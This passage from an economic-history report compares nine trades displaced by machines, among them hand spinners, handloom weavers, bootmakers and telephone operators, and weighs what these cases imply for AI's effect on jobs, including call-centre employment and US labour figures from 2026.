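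Age and sex also determined who got the remaining telephone jobs. Callers still needed help with long-distance calls and emergencies, and companies preferred experienced women for this work. Most operators in 1920 were women aged 16–25, but by 1940 less than a third were. AT&T also hired technicians to maintain the switches, nearly all of them men. Black women had little chance of either kind of work because AT&T did not employ Black operators until after 1940.

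## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares nine trades. A trade counts as having collapsed once about two-thirds of its jobs were gone, or about two-thirds of its output where nobody counted the jobs. The shares for British trades before 1850 are rough because they assume that half the population worked.

| Trade | Share of workforce | Years from first use to collapse | Demand for the product | Incumbents | Entrants | Organised resistance | Evidence |
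|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribes | Unknown | About 35 | Grew strongly, probably not enough | Unknown | Unknown | Petition in Genoa | Poor |
| Hand spinners, Britain | About 16%, many part-time | About 60 | Grew far less than output per worker | Falling pay, less work | Little work for women in many villages | Machine-breaking | Fair |
| Framework knitters, Midlands | About 0.5% | No collapse by 1844 | Grew | Decades of low pay | Kept joining, for low pay | Frame-breaking, petitions | Fair |
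| Croppers, Yorkshire | Under 0.1% | About 15 once machines spread | Probably hardly rose | A third without work in 1817, then unknown | Unknown | Machine-breaking, petitions | Fair for 1817, then poor |
| Cotton handloom weavers, Britain | 3–4% | About 40 | Grew strongly, but factories got the work | Pay collapsed | Kept joining until about 1830, then many went to mills | Attacks on looms, petitions | Fair |
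| Lamplighters, New York | Under 0.1% | About 50 | More lamps, but no more lighting work | Unknown | Unknown | Strike in 1907, aim unknown | Poor |
| Craft bootmakers, England | About 3% | About 50 | Grew enough to keep total jobs steady | Rarely lost jobs, pay unknown | Fewer openings, later careers unknown | Long strike | Good on jobs |
| Shoemakers, United States | About 1% | Unknown, but machines made 40% of shoes after 10 | Grew, but not enough at first | Worse jobs, less property | Sons in lower-paid work | Union from 1867 | Good |
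| Telephone operators, United States | About 0.5% | Over 50 nationally, at once in each city | Grew, but not because calls got cheaper | Fewer in work, lower-paid jobs | Found other work | Little | Good |

In most of these trades, people bought more of the product and the machines created some new jobs, but those jobs usually went to people other than the displaced workers. Mill owners wanted women and children rather than male weavers, shoe factories hired younger workers, and the technicians who looked after telephone switches were nearly all men. The clearest exception is Baltimore, where many lamplighters later maintained electric lamps.

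The trades differ much more in how badly the workers fared. Common explanations are the speed of the change, the size of the trade, demand for the product, the other work available, and the workers' power to resist or get help. Nine cases are too few to show which of these matters most, especially as five are British and four come from the textile industry, but one case that doesn't fit an explanation is enough to show that the explanation is incomplete.

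### Speed relative to a working life

The two shoe trades are the best evidence that the speed of change matters. The English craft shrank over about 50 years and few bootmakers lost their jobs, while the American machine took much of the market within ten years and pushed many shoemakers into worse work.

Hand spinning took about 60 years to disappear, but its loss still did great harm, because a slow decline protects only people who already have the job. A slow decline in jobs doesn't protect pay either. Handloom weavers' average pay fell by 59% between 1806 and 1820, while the trade was still growing.

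Telephone operating was automated slowly across the country but suddenly in each city. Feigenbaum and Gross say the national pace was slow partly because AT&T had built its equipment, prices and billing around operators and had to change all of these too. Dial service also saved much less in small towns than in big cities. But once a company had chosen a city, it prepared for two or three years and then switched it over in a few minutes.

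Two or three years could have been enough to avoid most dismissals, because operators rarely stayed long. If 40% of them left each year and a company stopped hiring three years before switching to dial, only 22% would still be there when it switched. AT&T expected dial to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%, so almost nobody would have had to be dismissed.

In practice, companies presumably needed a full staff until the last day, and older operators were leaving at a rate far below 40% a year. Feigenbaum and Gross find that a switch reduced a woman's chance of still being an operator ten years later by 5 percentage points if she had been aged 16–20, and by 12 points if she had been over 25. Operators were also somewhat more likely to move away from cities that switched, especially if they had been over 20.

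The speed of change is therefore a good guide to how many existing workers will lose their jobs, provided it is measured locally and compared with how long people normally stay in those jobs.

### The size of the trade

Hand spinning employed so many people that no other industry could easily have absorbed everyone who lost that work. According to Schneider, the equivalent of about 7.5% of the population would have needed work outside the new factories.

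But workers in a small trade can suffer too. Fewer than one in a thousand workers was a cropper, and a third of croppers had no work in 1817. Bootmaking, by contrast, was England's fifth-largest occupation in 1851, according to Platypus Economics, and most people already in the trade kept their jobs.

Telephone operators were a small share of all workers, but the job was concentrated among young women. When a city adopted dial switching, it lost nearly 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women. Because many women held each job in turn, Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the change may have removed a possible first job for 10–15% of the generations most affected. Even so, later groups of young women were as likely to have work as earlier ones.

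Geography can concentrate job losses in the same way. Framework knitting employed perhaps one British worker in 200, but it was the main trade of whole villages, so in a bad year few people there had money to spend on anything else. A trade's national size therefore mostly determines whether its collapse shows up in national figures.

### Demand for the product

English bootmaking is the best example of rising demand offsetting job losses. About 70,000 craft jobs remained in 1911, alongside 144,000 new ones. If each new worker made four times as many boots as a craftsman, the trade made nearly three times as many as in 1851. England's population had almost doubled, so sales per person had to rise by only about half. The increase needed was actually smaller, because some of the new workers were clerks and foremen who made no boots.

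Platypus Economics compares bootmaking to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. But there was a limit to how much rising sales could help workers. Boot sales could triple in 60 years, whereas yarn sales would have had to grow 100-fold to keep every hand spinner at work.

Bootmaking also can't show whether demand or the speed of adoption mattered more. According to the abstract of Vipond's study, published by Marginal Revolution, both "slow adoption and persistent demand" protected the incumbents.

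In other trades, growing demand didn't help the workers. New York's extra street lamps needed no extra lamplighters, and power looms wove the extra cloth. The framework knitters did get more work as their trade grew, but there were so many of them that their pay stayed low.

Avoiding lasting unemployment did not always depend on demand for the product, since the young women who might have become telephone operators found jobs in other industries. Rising sales protect a trade's jobs only if the extra output still needs its workers, and they protect its pay only if not too many newcomers join the trade.

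### Other work within reach

Young women in cities that switched to dial had other jobs to go to. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, the share of young working women who were typists and secretaries rose by about 0.5 percentage points, and the share in restaurant work rose by about 0.8 points. If those who would have become operators had spread evenly across existing occupations, the shares would have risen by only 0.18 and 0.06 points. The newcomers don't seem to have pushed other groups out of these jobs.

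Many hand spinners had no similar work nearby. They needed work that a woman could do in a farming village in winter while caring for children. The male handloom weavers of Lancashire had cotton mills growing all around them, but few mills would hire them because employers wanted workers of a different age or sex.

A slump could also keep displaced workers from finding other jobs, as it did for the croppers after the Napoleonic Wars and for some young women during the Great Depression.

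Most American shoemakers exposed to the machine found other work, but they still lost pay and property because the skill they had spent years learning was now worth much less.

Of the five explanations, this one best accounts for who ended up without work, but the comparison favors it unfairly because "within reach" is vague enough to fit many outcomes after the fact. A fair test would require a list of the jobs open to people of a given age and sex in each district before the machine arrived, and historians can't compile one for most of these trades.

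### Bargaining power and public relief

Workers with enough power could sometimes delay the adoption of a machine. The Wiltshire shearmen may have won a delay of up to 14 years through violence. Schneider and Vipond give the more recent example of dockworkers. Container shipping threatened their jobs by the 1970s, but in some countries their unions held off layoffs for decades, long enough for many dockworkers to retire.

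But how much power workers had didn't always determine how they fared. The Yorkshire croppers were among the best-organised workers in the textile industry, and they lost. According to Platypus Economics, thousands of bootmakers in at least one English district went on strike against the new machines for more than a year. The machines spread anyway, but most bootmakers already in the trade kept their jobs.

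Organising may even have encouraged employers to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where telephone operators had formed a union by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have switched to dial by 1940, after adjusting for population, income and other differences. The link is weaker in some versions of their analysis. Company unions had also replaced the independent ones by the early 1920s, so unions probably had little influence after that.

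Delay can also do harm. Schneider and Vipond note that local machine-breaking may have contributed to later industrial decline in some areas. If so, the delay that helped older workers keep their jobs also hurt the next generation, who grew up in a district that had fallen behind. They also cite Alessandro Nuvolari's argument that many machine-breakers were trying to steer employers away from machines that replaced skill and required factory discipline, rather than to stop all invention. That fits what happened in Lancashire in 1779, when crowds spared the small jennies.

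The effect of public relief is much harder to judge, because none of the nine trades is known to have received generous compensation from the state. Parliament declined to give special help to the spinners in 1780, the croppers in 1817 and the handloom weavers in 1835. Parish relief kept many poor families alive, but it didn't replace what they had earned. Some telephone companies asked local businesses to find jobs for the operators they were dismissing, which probably helped a few women.

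### Trades that grew before they shrank

New technology created or enlarged some of these trades before a later technology destroyed them. Spinning machines expanded cotton handloom weaving, gas expanded lamplighting, and the telephone created the operator's job. The new machines brought no such growth for hand spinners, croppers and craft bootmakers.

Framework knitters also owed their trade to a machine, the stocking frame. According to a well-known story that Schneider and Vipond repeat, William Lee asked for a patent on the frame in 1589, and Elizabeth I objected that it would turn her poor subjects into beggars. What happened to the hand knitters she had in mind is also largely unknown.

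A boom of this kind often comes from a bottleneck. When a machine speeds up one step, employers need more people for the next, until that step becomes the most attractive one to mechanise. Weaving became the bottleneck after spinning was mechanised, and in bootmaking, faster stitching put pressure on the later steps.

In telephone exchanges, growth caused the bottleneck. A network of *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so doubling the subscribers from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the number of possible connections from nearly 50 million to nearly 200 million. As cities grew, calls had to pass through more operators, so the cost of serving each subscriber rose. By the 1920s operators made up over half of AT&T's workforce, so the company had a strong reason to replace them.

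Machines created good jobs for handloom weavers and telephone operators, but only for about 40 years in each case. Someone looking at the weavers in 1800 or the operators in 1910, during the boom, could therefore easily have taken them as proof that machines create good jobs and missed that the benefit was temporary.

A boom also leaves a trade full of young workers, so a sudden fall in demand is likely to push people out. But an earlier boom doesn't predict how severe the harm will be. The weavers were ruined, while the young women who came after the operators found other work. Hand spinning was the largest loss, even though machines had not created a boom in it.

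### Why people remember some trades and not others

People who judge technology by a list of vanished jobs will overestimate how often it eliminates an occupation. Scribes and lamplighters are memorable examples because hardly anyone does these jobs now. English bootmaking changed just as thoroughly, but it is a less memorable example because it had nearly as many workers at the end as at the start.

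The usual list also leaves out hand spinners, whose job losses were the biggest. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, name handloom weavers, bank tellers and telephone operators as typical examples in discussions of AI. Hand spinners outnumbered cotton handloom weavers by about three to one.

Historians knew that hand spinning had disappeared, but many treated it as a minor matter. According to Schneider and Vipond, J. H. Clapham wrote in 1926, without giving evidence, that other rural work had replaced it. T. S. Ashton mentioned technological unemployment in a general history in 1948, then left it out of an article on living standards a year later. Later contributors to the debate on living standards concentrated on unemployment among men. The main objections came from historians of women's work, beginning with Ivy Pinchbeck in 1930.

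Schneider attributes the neglect to the thin records of women's work, the belief that women had given up the work by choice, and economic historians' failure to consider using written descriptions to measure the loss. The Luddites, by contrast, appear in records of trials, troop movements and debates in Parliament.

Hand spinning is not a typical case either because, as Schneider points out, few technologies have affected so many workers or raised productivity so much. Replacing the lamplighters with the spinners as the standard example would wrongly suggest that every machine has the same effect. Schneider and Jonathan Jayes are now studying other trades and have found long-term unemployment in some of them too.

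The evidence is also biased because job losses with good records are more likely to be studied. Feigenbaum and Gross chose telephone operators partly because the census counted them separately and each changeover to mechanical switching had an exact date. The effects of a machine that gradually takes over a quarter of somebody's job are much harder to study.

Some researchers study many trades at once instead of picking a few. Schneider and Vipond cite a study by Jeremy Atack, Robert Margo and colleagues, based on a US government survey from the 1890s, which finds that mechanisation both destroyed and created jobs. Another, by Leonid Kogan and colleagues, finds lower wages and fewer jobs in industries exposed to new technology. NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* describes a study that uses patents to measure how exposed each American occupation was to new technology between 1850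 and 2020. Such studies give a fairer picture of how common job losses are, but averages across occupations can't show what happened to a particular weaver or her children.

### What remains unstudied

Most research on technology and jobs covers recent decades. *Technology and jobs* (2022) reviews 127 studies published between 1988 and 2021, all of them about industrialised economies since the 1980s. People who started work in 1990 haven't yet retired, so these studies can't measure effects over whole careers, let alone on the next generation.

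Older episodes would allow researchers to study the effects on later generations, but few have tried. When Schneider and Vipond published their review in 2023, they knew of no research on how unequal access to new jobs affected later generations. The study of American shoemakers' sons, published in 2024, fills a small part of this gap, but there is no comparable study of hand spinners' daughters.

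The review also suggests research on places that fell behind. Economists have found that new kinds of work tend to appear where earlier ones did, but they don't fully understand why. A long-run history of a district that lost its main trade could show whether the machine caused its later poverty or the district was already in decline.

Historians have described plenty of riots and strikes against new machines, but have done much less to measure whether this resistance changed how fast employers adopted machines or which ones they chose. Episodes in which resistance succeeded would be especially useful to study, but they are easy to miss because the job did not vanish.

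Researchers also know little about how work changed for those who kept a job. For example, replacing sail with steam raised the average wage on ships by about 40%, according to a study that Schneider and Vipond cite, but it also reduced demand for able seamen and sailmakers. We cannot tell from the higher average what the sailmakers did next, and few studies systematically compare pace, danger or control over the work before and after a machine was introduced.

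The largest gap in the evidence may be geographical. Schneider and Vipond draw mainly on Europe and the United States, and they note that most research on the future of work examines one country at a time. A machine can destroy jobs in a country that never installs it, if that country imports the cheaper goods. A study limited to the country that installs the machine would include the new factory jobs but miss the workers abroad who lost theirs.

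## What the episodes imply for predictions about AI and jobs

At the end of his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", Sam Altman writes that many of today's jobs would have looked like "trifling wastes of time" a few hundred years ago, but "nobody is looking back at the past ...". *Where Sam Altman Gets It Terribly Wrong* quotes the passage, in which Altman also says that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable. Other writers conclude from the same history that AI could ruin a generation of workers. Still others think the history is a poor guide, because AI may be able to do both the old jobs and the new ones.

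### New work for old

McKay's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age* quotes a prediction from Altman's essay that AI will change labour markets in good and bad ways, though most jobs will change "more slowly than most people think". Altman is not afraid that people will run out of things to do, even if the new work doesn't look like a real job to us.

Lamplighters are a weak example for this argument, because nobody knows what most of them did next. Prosperity in 2024 also did not help a man who was looking for work in New York in 1929. Hoel (2025), in *In the Light of Victory, He Himself Shall Disappear*, objects that people loved lamplighters. Charles Dickens wrote a play about one, and Robert Louis Stevenson published a plea for gas lamps. But neither writer worked as a lamplighter, so their affection shows little about whether the job was a good one.

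Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) conclude in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* that technological unemployment did not occur on a large scale during the Industrial Revolution. Machines could replace only a limited range of human activities, and they created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Inventors also developed new products, which led to industries that economists of the time had not foreseen. A displaced weaver's children could become engineers or telegraph operators.

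Mokyr and colleagues are less optimistic than Altman about people who live through the transition. They accept that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. They also think governments may have to top up some workers' wages this time, and perhaps provide more food, housing, education and health care.

Earlier alarms support scepticism about predictions that AI will cause lasting unemployment. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader's prediction that, within thirty years, 2% of the world's workers could make all the goods people needed. This had not come true by 2025.

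Displaced workers benefit from new jobs only if the jobs arrive while they are still of working age, in places they can reach, and with employers who will hire them. The hand spinners are the hardest case for the argument that new jobs eventually outnumber lost ones, since many parishes still had too little work for women some 60 years after the first spinning machines. Mokyr and colleagues say that handloom weavers and framework knitters suffered most, and that factories wiped out both trades quite rapidly after 1815. The knitting trade in fact kept growing for decades. The spinners' case does not refute the argument, but it shows that the new jobs can take longer than a career to arrive.

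### A working lifetime of losses

Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that machines which replace workers can leave them worse off for decades, even if later generations gain. In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), the journalist Brian Merchant retells the Luddite attacks as a fight over who controls machines, and compares the mill owners with today's technology companies. Acemoglu and Johnson draw a similar warning from the handloom weavers.

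Schneider calls the hand spinners' unemployment "a cautionary tale for the future of employment" and names Mokyr as one of the economists whose optimism it contradicts. Schneider and Vipond go further and suggest that the first Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent for the changes now coming, because of its scale. If so, most of the trades in this report are too small to be much of a guide.

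Some optimists dispute the history itself. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that promotes innovation, says people have "wrongly bought into" the idea that technology hurts workers. It rejects the claim that ordinary British workers waited more than half a century to benefit. Gregory Clark's estimate of average wages gives this view some support, and Feinstein's gives much less. Neither average shows what happened to the weavers, whose pay collapsed while building labourers' pay rose.

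Anyone who uses these cases to warn about AI is assuming that it will replace people faster than they retire or find comparable work. English bootmaking fits that assumption least well, because machines transformed the trade but few of the people already in it lost their jobs.

Rapid change in the mix of jobs does not always harm workers. *The jobs apocalypse* reports that in the mid-20th century, jobs at times moved between industries or occupations at more than double today's rate. Yet many people remember those years for rising wages and widening opportunity. American output per person was growing by 2.5% a year, so someone who left a shrinking industry probably had a growing one to go to.

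### Leontief's horses

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief thought that technology might displace people as it had displaced horses. *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (Leontief, 1983) compares workers to farm horses, which tractors replaced until none were left at work.

Horses had survived many earlier machines. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a horse could pull about 50 times as much weight on a canal as on a road. Some people therefore expected canals to reduce the need for horses, but demand for them held steady or grew because people moved far more goods. Railways then destroyed long-distance coaching. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the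 number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, six times as many as in 1840, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). An optimist that year could have pointed to a long record of failed predictions of the horse's decline, but by 1960 there were three million. Canals and railways had replaced horses in some tasks and increased the need for them in others, whereas cars, lorries and tractors could eventually do nearly all of their work.

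Leontief feared that computers would have the same effect on people. *Automation and job loss* (2016) quotes him arguing in 1982 that past experience was no longer a reliable guide, because machines that replaced muscle were giving way to machines that did mental work. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* makes the same argument against Mokyr and colleagues, and says this leaves people with "only our smiles" and whatever brainwork computers can't yet do. Mokyr and colleagues had called it "frighteningly plausible that this time will be different", but concluded that lasting mass unemployment was very unlikely.

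*Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) also uses horses to show how productivity figures can mislead. Suppose a farm harvests 1,000 tons with 20 horses, and tractors then replace 15 of them. If the harvest stays the same, output per horse rises from 50 tons to 200, even though the farmer is about to sell the remaining five. Similarly, a rise in output per worker after a company adopts AI doesn't show that the remaining workers' jobs are safe.

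Leontief's warning about people has not come true so far. American unemployment was above 10% in 1982 and seemed to be rising from one business cycle to the next, but it has generally been far lower since.

Leontief's own example of telephone operators was also difficult for his argument. He noted that a million long-distance calls had once required several thousand operators, but by 1979 required only a few dozen. Yet when the dial telephone replaced operators, the young women who would have taken those jobs found other work, because a telephone switch could not type a letter or serve lunch. Leontief feared machines that could also do the next job, which none of the historical trades had faced.

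Unlike horses, people could also use votes, ownership or revolt to get an income without work. Leontief wrote that humans "are not horses", because they can reason and vote. He wanted shorter working hours and government payments to keep family incomes rising. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can own machines and can revolt. They suggest sharing the profits from automation, as Alaska does with some of its oil money, although its payment of $1,884 to each eligible resident in 2014 was far too small to live on.

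Their strongest reason for expecting human work to last is that people often want to deal with other people, such as teachers, therapists and sports coaches. People similarly still want horses for racing and pony rides, but this provides work for very few horses.

### When work pays less than a living

Mokyr and colleagues answer fears about machines that can do almost anything mainly by citing comparative advantage. Even if one producer is better than another at every task, both can be useful if each does what it is *relatively* best at. They call it "nonsensical" to imagine machines with a comparative advantage in everything, and they are right, because a machine that spends an hour on one task gives up an hour on another. In *Human life in a post-AGI world*, Cowen also cites comparative advantage as a reason not to expect mass unemployment, even from AI with general human abilities, and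 thinks people will probably have more leisure instead.

The essay on horses shows why this is less reassuring than it sounds. Its example gives a horse and a tractor these abilities:

| | Acres ploughed in a day | Or ton-miles hauled in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 5 |
| Tractor | 5 | 50 |

A ton-mile is one ton moved one mile. In the time each needs to plough an acre, the horse could haul 5 ton-miles and the tractor could haul 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If the horse takes over one acre of ploughing from the tractor, the tractor has time to haul an extra 10 ton-miles.

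If hauling earns 20 cents a ton-mile, the horse is worth $2 a day to the farmer. If cheaper lorries push the rate down to 10 cents, it is worth $1. A farmer whose horse costs $1.50 a day to keep will keep it in the first case but not in the second, although its comparative advantage is the same in both. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that the horse has useful work to do, but not that the work will cover the cost of keeping it.

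Cheaper goods can help by lowering the cost of living. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which slowed the horses' decline without stopping it. Horses also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, and tractors did little to make these cheaper. People would be in a similar position if AI made films and legal advice nearly free but did not lower rents.

Of the historical cases, the handloom weavers came closest to this outcome. They had plenty of work, but by the 1830s a family could have very little left from their earnings after paying the rent and the costs of the loom. Had anyone calculated an unemployment rate, they would have counted the weavers as employed.

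In a comment beneath the essay, its author sketches how full automation could lower everyone's wages. Investors can either equip workers or buy self-running machines. In a standard version of this model, workers with equipment produce *AK*^*α*^*L*^(1−*α*)^, where *K* is their equipment, *L* is the number of workers, *α* is the share of this output that goes to the equipment's owners, and *A* measures how well workers and equipment perform together. Each unit of self-running equipment produces *B*. As *B* rises, investors move their money into self-running machines, so workers have less equipment and produce less.

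If *α* is a third, as is usually assumed, wages are proportional to the square root of *A*³/*B*. When *B* quadruples and *A* stays the same, wages halve. If *A* grows by 2% a year and *B* by 10%, wages fall by about 2% a year. Wages don't fall if *A* grows at least a third as fast as *B*.

Total output grows in either case, so there would be more than enough to support everyone if the owners of the machines shared it. In the model, people and machines are assumed to make the same things. But if customers will pay extra for a human teacher or nurse, wages might not fall as far.

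### How many jobs at once, and how fast

In the historical cases, most displaced workers who did well moved into work that the new machine had not reached. Former cotton spinners took up weaving while it was still a hand trade, and young women became typists instead of telephone operators. If AI affects typing, telephone work and bookkeeping at the same time, someone who loses one of these jobs can't rely on the others. The number of occupations affected at once therefore matters more than the number of jobs lost in any single one. Physical jobs would still be open, but more people would compete for them, as happened in handloom weaving.

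How quickly employers adopt a technology also matters. In 1767 the economist James Steuart argued that machines would normally cause unemployment only if they were introduced very suddenly. *What will be left for us to work on?* argues that adapting to AI will take decades and has not really begun, even in software engineering, which adopted AI coding tools early. If so, many of today's workers could finish their careers before the change is complete, as the English bootmakers did.

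But people may still lose their jobs to a technology that spreads slowly at first. In 1940 most American farms had horses or mules but no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor but no horses or mules. Early tractors were huge and could not work among growing crops. Engineers made them smaller and more versatile, and by 1960 farm horses had almost disappeared.

Gradual change in a national average can hide sudden local changes, as it did for telephone operators. A company that moves its customer service to AI could cause a similarly sudden change where its staff work, whatever is happening in the rest of the economy.

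Forecasts of what machines will be able to do have not been very reliable either. In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought it unlikely that machines would replace human labour within a decade. They were right about employment, but they expected people's mental advantages to be even greater than their physical ones, and AI has since advanced much further in programming than in clearing restaurant tables.

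### Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs

In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in under five years. Hoel reports that Amodei also predicted unemployment would rise to between 10% and 20%.

The first part of this prediction could come true without many dismissals. Suppose a firm has 90 junior staff who each stay for three years, so 30 leave every year. If it hires only 15 replacements a year, it will have 45 juniors after three years without dismissing anyone. The 45 people it didn't hire lose out, and they may not know that they would once have got a job there.

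Past job losses often fell on people just entering the workforce, such as the sons of American shoemakers. The young women who came after the telephone operators are an encouraging exception, because they found other work. Whether today's graduates fare as well depends on what other work employers offer them.

Early signs are consistent with Amodei's concern but do not confirm it. Hoel quotes a 2025 *New York Times* report that unemployment among recent American graduates had risen to 5.8% and that the problem was concentrated in technical fields such as finance and computer science. AI had made faster gains in those fields, but a slump in technology hiring would also have hurt these graduates.

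The Korean article *New Recruits and Call Centres Are at Risk* (Lee, 2026) describes broader evidence from August 2026 research by the bank Goldman Sachs. Since the second half of 2022, job growth has slowed more in industries where AI could automate more of the work. The pattern is clearest in Germany, Australia and the United States, and strongest for call centres and entry-level jobs. However, ChatGPT only came out at the end of November 2022, so AI can hardly explain the very start of the slowdown. These industries may also still have been adding jobs, but more slowly.

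### Call centres

Call centres are the nearest modern equivalent of the telephone exchange. Worldwide employment in them is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. The firm compared employment in each quarter since 2009 with the same quarter a year earlier. Only the latest eight of the 70 comparisons showed a fall, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

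In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office and administrative work. After the launch of ChatGPT it stalled or fell, while the rest of white-collar work kept growing. A general slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, but other causes that affect only call centres, such as customers doing more for themselves online, are still possible.

The fall is still small enough that attrition could explain it. In the roughly two and a half years since the peak, a trade with 40-year careers would lose about 6% of its workers to retirement even if employers dismissed nobody, and few people stay in a call centre for 40 years. The fall may therefore have hurt mainly new entrants so far. Revelio Labs describes call centres as one of the most reliable routes into formal office work in poorer countries, and cites International Labour Organization research that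 such entry-level jobs have been especially important for women and young people.

Workers who leave call centres often move to lower-paid jobs. In the middle-income countries studied, only 10.8% of those who move to another job go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. American shoemakers had a similar experience, though the call-centre figures include people who chose to leave.

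Outsourcing employment has kept growing in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasts this growth with Altman's prediction that customer support jobs would be "totally gone". The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts this employment at about 1.9 million in 2025, but identifies entry-level opportunities as the weak point.

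These findings are compatible with the global decline that Revelio Labs reports. The Philippine total includes information technology and other business services as well as call centres. Rogelberg suggests in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that companies may also be moving work abroad faster than they automate it. The decline began in high-income countries, so some of the Philippine growth may have displaced workers there. English bootmaking likewise grew in parts of the Midlands while it shrank elsewhere.

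### American unemployment in late 2026

The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). That is far below Amodei's 10–20%, though the deadline for his prediction is 2030. One economist Rainey quotes called the figures "awesomely strong" and said the country was at or very near full employment.

The rest of the report was weaker. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that forecasters had expected 90,000 new jobs and that the government cut its figures for September and October by 78,000. The unemployment rate fell only because people stopped working or looking for work. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. If all of that million still wanted jobs, the true unemployment rate would be about 4.6%, but many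 had probably retired or left the country, so it is likely to be lower.

AI is not an obvious cause of the weak hiring. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, more than any other sector Rainey lists, and few jobs in that sector involve work a chatbot can do. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by heavy investment in AI. Building new machines creates work, as it did for 19th-century mechanics, but laid-off call-centre workers won't necessarily get those jobs.

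Pay is a little more worrying than unemployment. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so an hour's work bought slightly less than before. One year is far too short to call this a new Engels' pause, and prices can rise faster than wages for reasons unrelated to technology. But an unemployment rate would not have shown the danger to British workers between 1800 and 1830 either, since most of them had work throughout.

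National figures also hide who gains and who loses, as the Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* points out. It mentions the economist Martha Gimbel's suggestion that people read novels of the period, such as Charlotte Brontë's *Shirley*, set during the Luddite attacks in Yorkshire. Records that follow individual workers would be a better guide. Researchers have traced the telephone operators of 1920 and could do the same for the call-centre workers of 2023, but they would have to wait until 2033 to find out whether those workers had comparable jobs ten years later.
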